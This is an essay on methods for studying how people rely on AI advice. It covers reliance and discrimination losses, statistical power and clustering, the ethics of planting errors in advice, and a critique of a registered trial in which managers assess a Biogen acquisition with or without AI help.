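People using AI may do worse than they could because they follow it too often or because they follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, separates these two losses. It defines reliance as how often a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, because following the AI has no meaning when the two answers match.

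Suppose again that the director is right on 60 of 100 possible market entries and the AI on 75, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 45 entries, and the AI is right on 30 of those. The director sides with the AI in 33 of the disagreements, and the AI is right in 26 of those 33.

| | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always following the AI | 75 |
| Always choosing whichever of the two is right | 90 |
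| Siding with the AI 33 times, in the best possible cases | 87 |
| The director's actual decisions | 79 |

At best, the director and the AI together could get 15 more decisions right than the AI alone. The director loses 3 of these by siding with the AI 33 times instead of 30, a *reliance loss* of 3 ÷ 15, or 0.20. She loses another 8 by siding with it in the wrong cases, a *discrimination loss* of 8 ÷ 15, or 0.53. Advising her to trust the AI less would recover at most 3 decisions. She would gain more from help recognising when it is likely to be wrong.

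Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with questions from an American law-school admission test. People relied on the AI somewhat too much, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the people that even a perfect decision maker would have gained little from adding human judgement, so the experiment was poorly suited to showing that people and AI can do better together than either does alone. Researchers who study planning should therefore check in a pilot that people and the AI have different strengths.

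The table assumes that a perfect reader of the file could always tell whether the person or the AI was right, which is rarely true of market entries. If nobody could have known the answer from the file, part of the apparent discrimination loss is bad luck. Guo and colleagues made a similar assumption in their main calculations, but reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method. The framework also limits people to choosing between their own answer and the AI's, while a board can combine two plans or think of a third.

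### How many people and how many plans

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, *s* and *t*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*s*(1 − *s*) + *t*(1 − *t*)] ÷ (*s* − *t*)²

Suppose an interface lowers the adoption of bad plans from 78% to 30% and raises the adoption of good ones from 78% to 90%. By the earlier table, accuracy rises from 75.6% to 85.2%, and a study that measures only accuracy would need about 264 decisions in each group. A study that measures how often people adopt flawed plans would need only about 13 flawed plans per group, which means 65 decisions if a fifth of plans are flawed and 26 if half are. The formula is rough for such small numbers, but planting errors and recording adoption clearly makes a much smaller study possible. In a study with four equal groups, testing for an interaction, such as whether freedom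 to depart from the plan helps more with flawed plans than with good ones, takes about four times as many decisions as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

These figures assume that the decisions are independent. If researchers assign whole management teams to use AI or not, members of the same team will influence one another, and the study contains less information than its headcount suggests. The usual correction divides the number of people by

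1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the size of each team and ρ measures how alike its members' answers are, from 0 to 1. With teams of five and ρ = 0.3, 400 people provide as much information as about 182 independent ones. If each team makes one joint decision, the study has 80 decisions, however many people took part.

Si and colleagues had 181 reviews of 43 projects. When they treated every review as independent, human ideas scored significantly higher overall than AI ideas (p = 0.01). When they averaged the reviews of each project, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.175). The first test was also one-sided, but the main reason for the change is that four reviews of one project are evidence about only that project. They got a clear result by comparing each idea's scores before and after it was tested, which removed the differences between strong and weak ideas from the comparison.

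If a thousand managers in a planning study all read a case about the same company, we learn little about planning at other companies, so it is better to spread the managers over 40 cases, each about a different company.

### Telling people what was false

A study with planted errors deceives its participants, even if the consent form warns that some advice may be wrong. That warning should be the same in every group, because it may make people more careful. Planting the errors in facts about invented companies limits the harm, because participants have no use for a false figure about a fictional oven maker outside the study, but could repeat a false claim about real Polish regulations in their next board paper.

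The debriefing in Camuffo's 2025 registration covers the study's purpose, the experimental conditions, the use of the data and whom to contact. That is enough for a study without planted errors. If researchers plant errors, they should also show each participant which statements were false, correct each one, and ask a few questions to check that the participant has understood the corrections. Once participants know about the deception, they should be able to withdraw their data. If their colleagues have yet to take part, the full explanation may have to wait, but researchers should immediately correct any false statement that could affect real work. Researchers should not plant errors in plans that a firm might carry out. They could ask managers to judge copies of past plans instead.

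### A registered trial on acquisitions

The Bocconi team behind Aristotle has designed a trial, *Theory-Based Acquisition Strategies* (2025), that avoids some weaknesses of its food-waste experiment. It is number 16459 in the American Economic Association's public trial registry, the AEA RCT Registry. At least 400 experienced managers from medical technology and biotechnology will assess a real acquisition by the biotechnology company Biogen. All will first watch a video on causal reasoning. About 100 will then work with web search only, 120 with web search and GPT-5.4, and 180 with web search and Aristotle. They will decide whether to proceed, name the highest price they would pay, explain their reasons, and estimate the chances that the seller would accept and that the purchase would earn a positive return.

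The team changed the plan substantially before fieldwork began. According to the AEA RCT Registry's record of changes, the October 2025 version planned for 300 managers, used o3-mini, and made expert ratings of the written theories a main outcome. The team then predicted that Aristotle would do better than ChatGPT. By April 2026, the main outcomes were the managers' estimates, their confidence, and how well their estimates matched what happened. The team now expects ChatGPT to have the larger effect, because it expects 90% of people offered ChatGPT to use it, but only 80% of those offered Aristotle. Replacing ratings with real results is an improvement, and because the changes were made before data collection, they can't have been a response to the findings.

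The match with reality is measured by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Over many events, better judgement produces lower scores, but here everyone judges the same acquisition. Suppose unaided managers give it a 60% chance of success and those with AI give it 70%. If it succeeds, their scores are 0.16 and 0.09, so AI appears to have helped. If it fails, they are 0.36 and 0.49, so AI appears to have done harm. The trial therefore can't separate better judgement from greater optimism, which AI increased in the food-waste experiment. Recruiting more managers would not solve this. The long-term measure covers seven objectives set by the board, but they all concern the same deal.

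The team will also compare the forecasts with how Biogen's share price moved when the company announced the purchase in September 2025. That movement was public months before the trial began, and every group can search the web, so some managers could look it up unless the case disguises the companies. The control group may also get AI help without meaning to, because search engines often put an AI-written summary above their results.

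The trial will estimate both the effect of being offered each AI system and the effect of using it. In its registration, "compliance" means using the assigned tool, not following its advice. The trial measures all outcomes after the AI help, so there is no decision from before the help to compare them with. It also doesn't plant errors in the AI's advice or include an arm in which the AI works alone. If managers with AI make worse forecasts, it will be hard to tell whether the AI advised them badly or they ignored good advice, although the chat logs may offer clues.

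The study is large enough to reliably detect only fairly large effects, because the team planned for differences of 0.45 standard deviations. In the food-waste experiment, GPT-4o improved plan ratings by about 0.2 standard deviations. This study's comparison of 100 unaided managers with 120 using GPT-5.4 would have only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect that small.

A study with the same 400 managers could answer more questions if each manager judged three acquisitions from a set of 40 that included some failures. Each acquisition would then have 30 judgements, and managers could no longer score well just by being optimistic. The acquisitions would have to be recent and anonymous to avoid training-data leakage. The researchers could also add an AI-alone arm, in which both systems assess every acquisition, and plant an error in some of the advice.

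According to the registration, fieldwork was due to end on 30 November 2026, and no results appear to be public yet. The comparison with the share price can be made first. The main long-term result won't be available until the last quarter of 2028 at the earliest, three years after Biogen completed the purchase.
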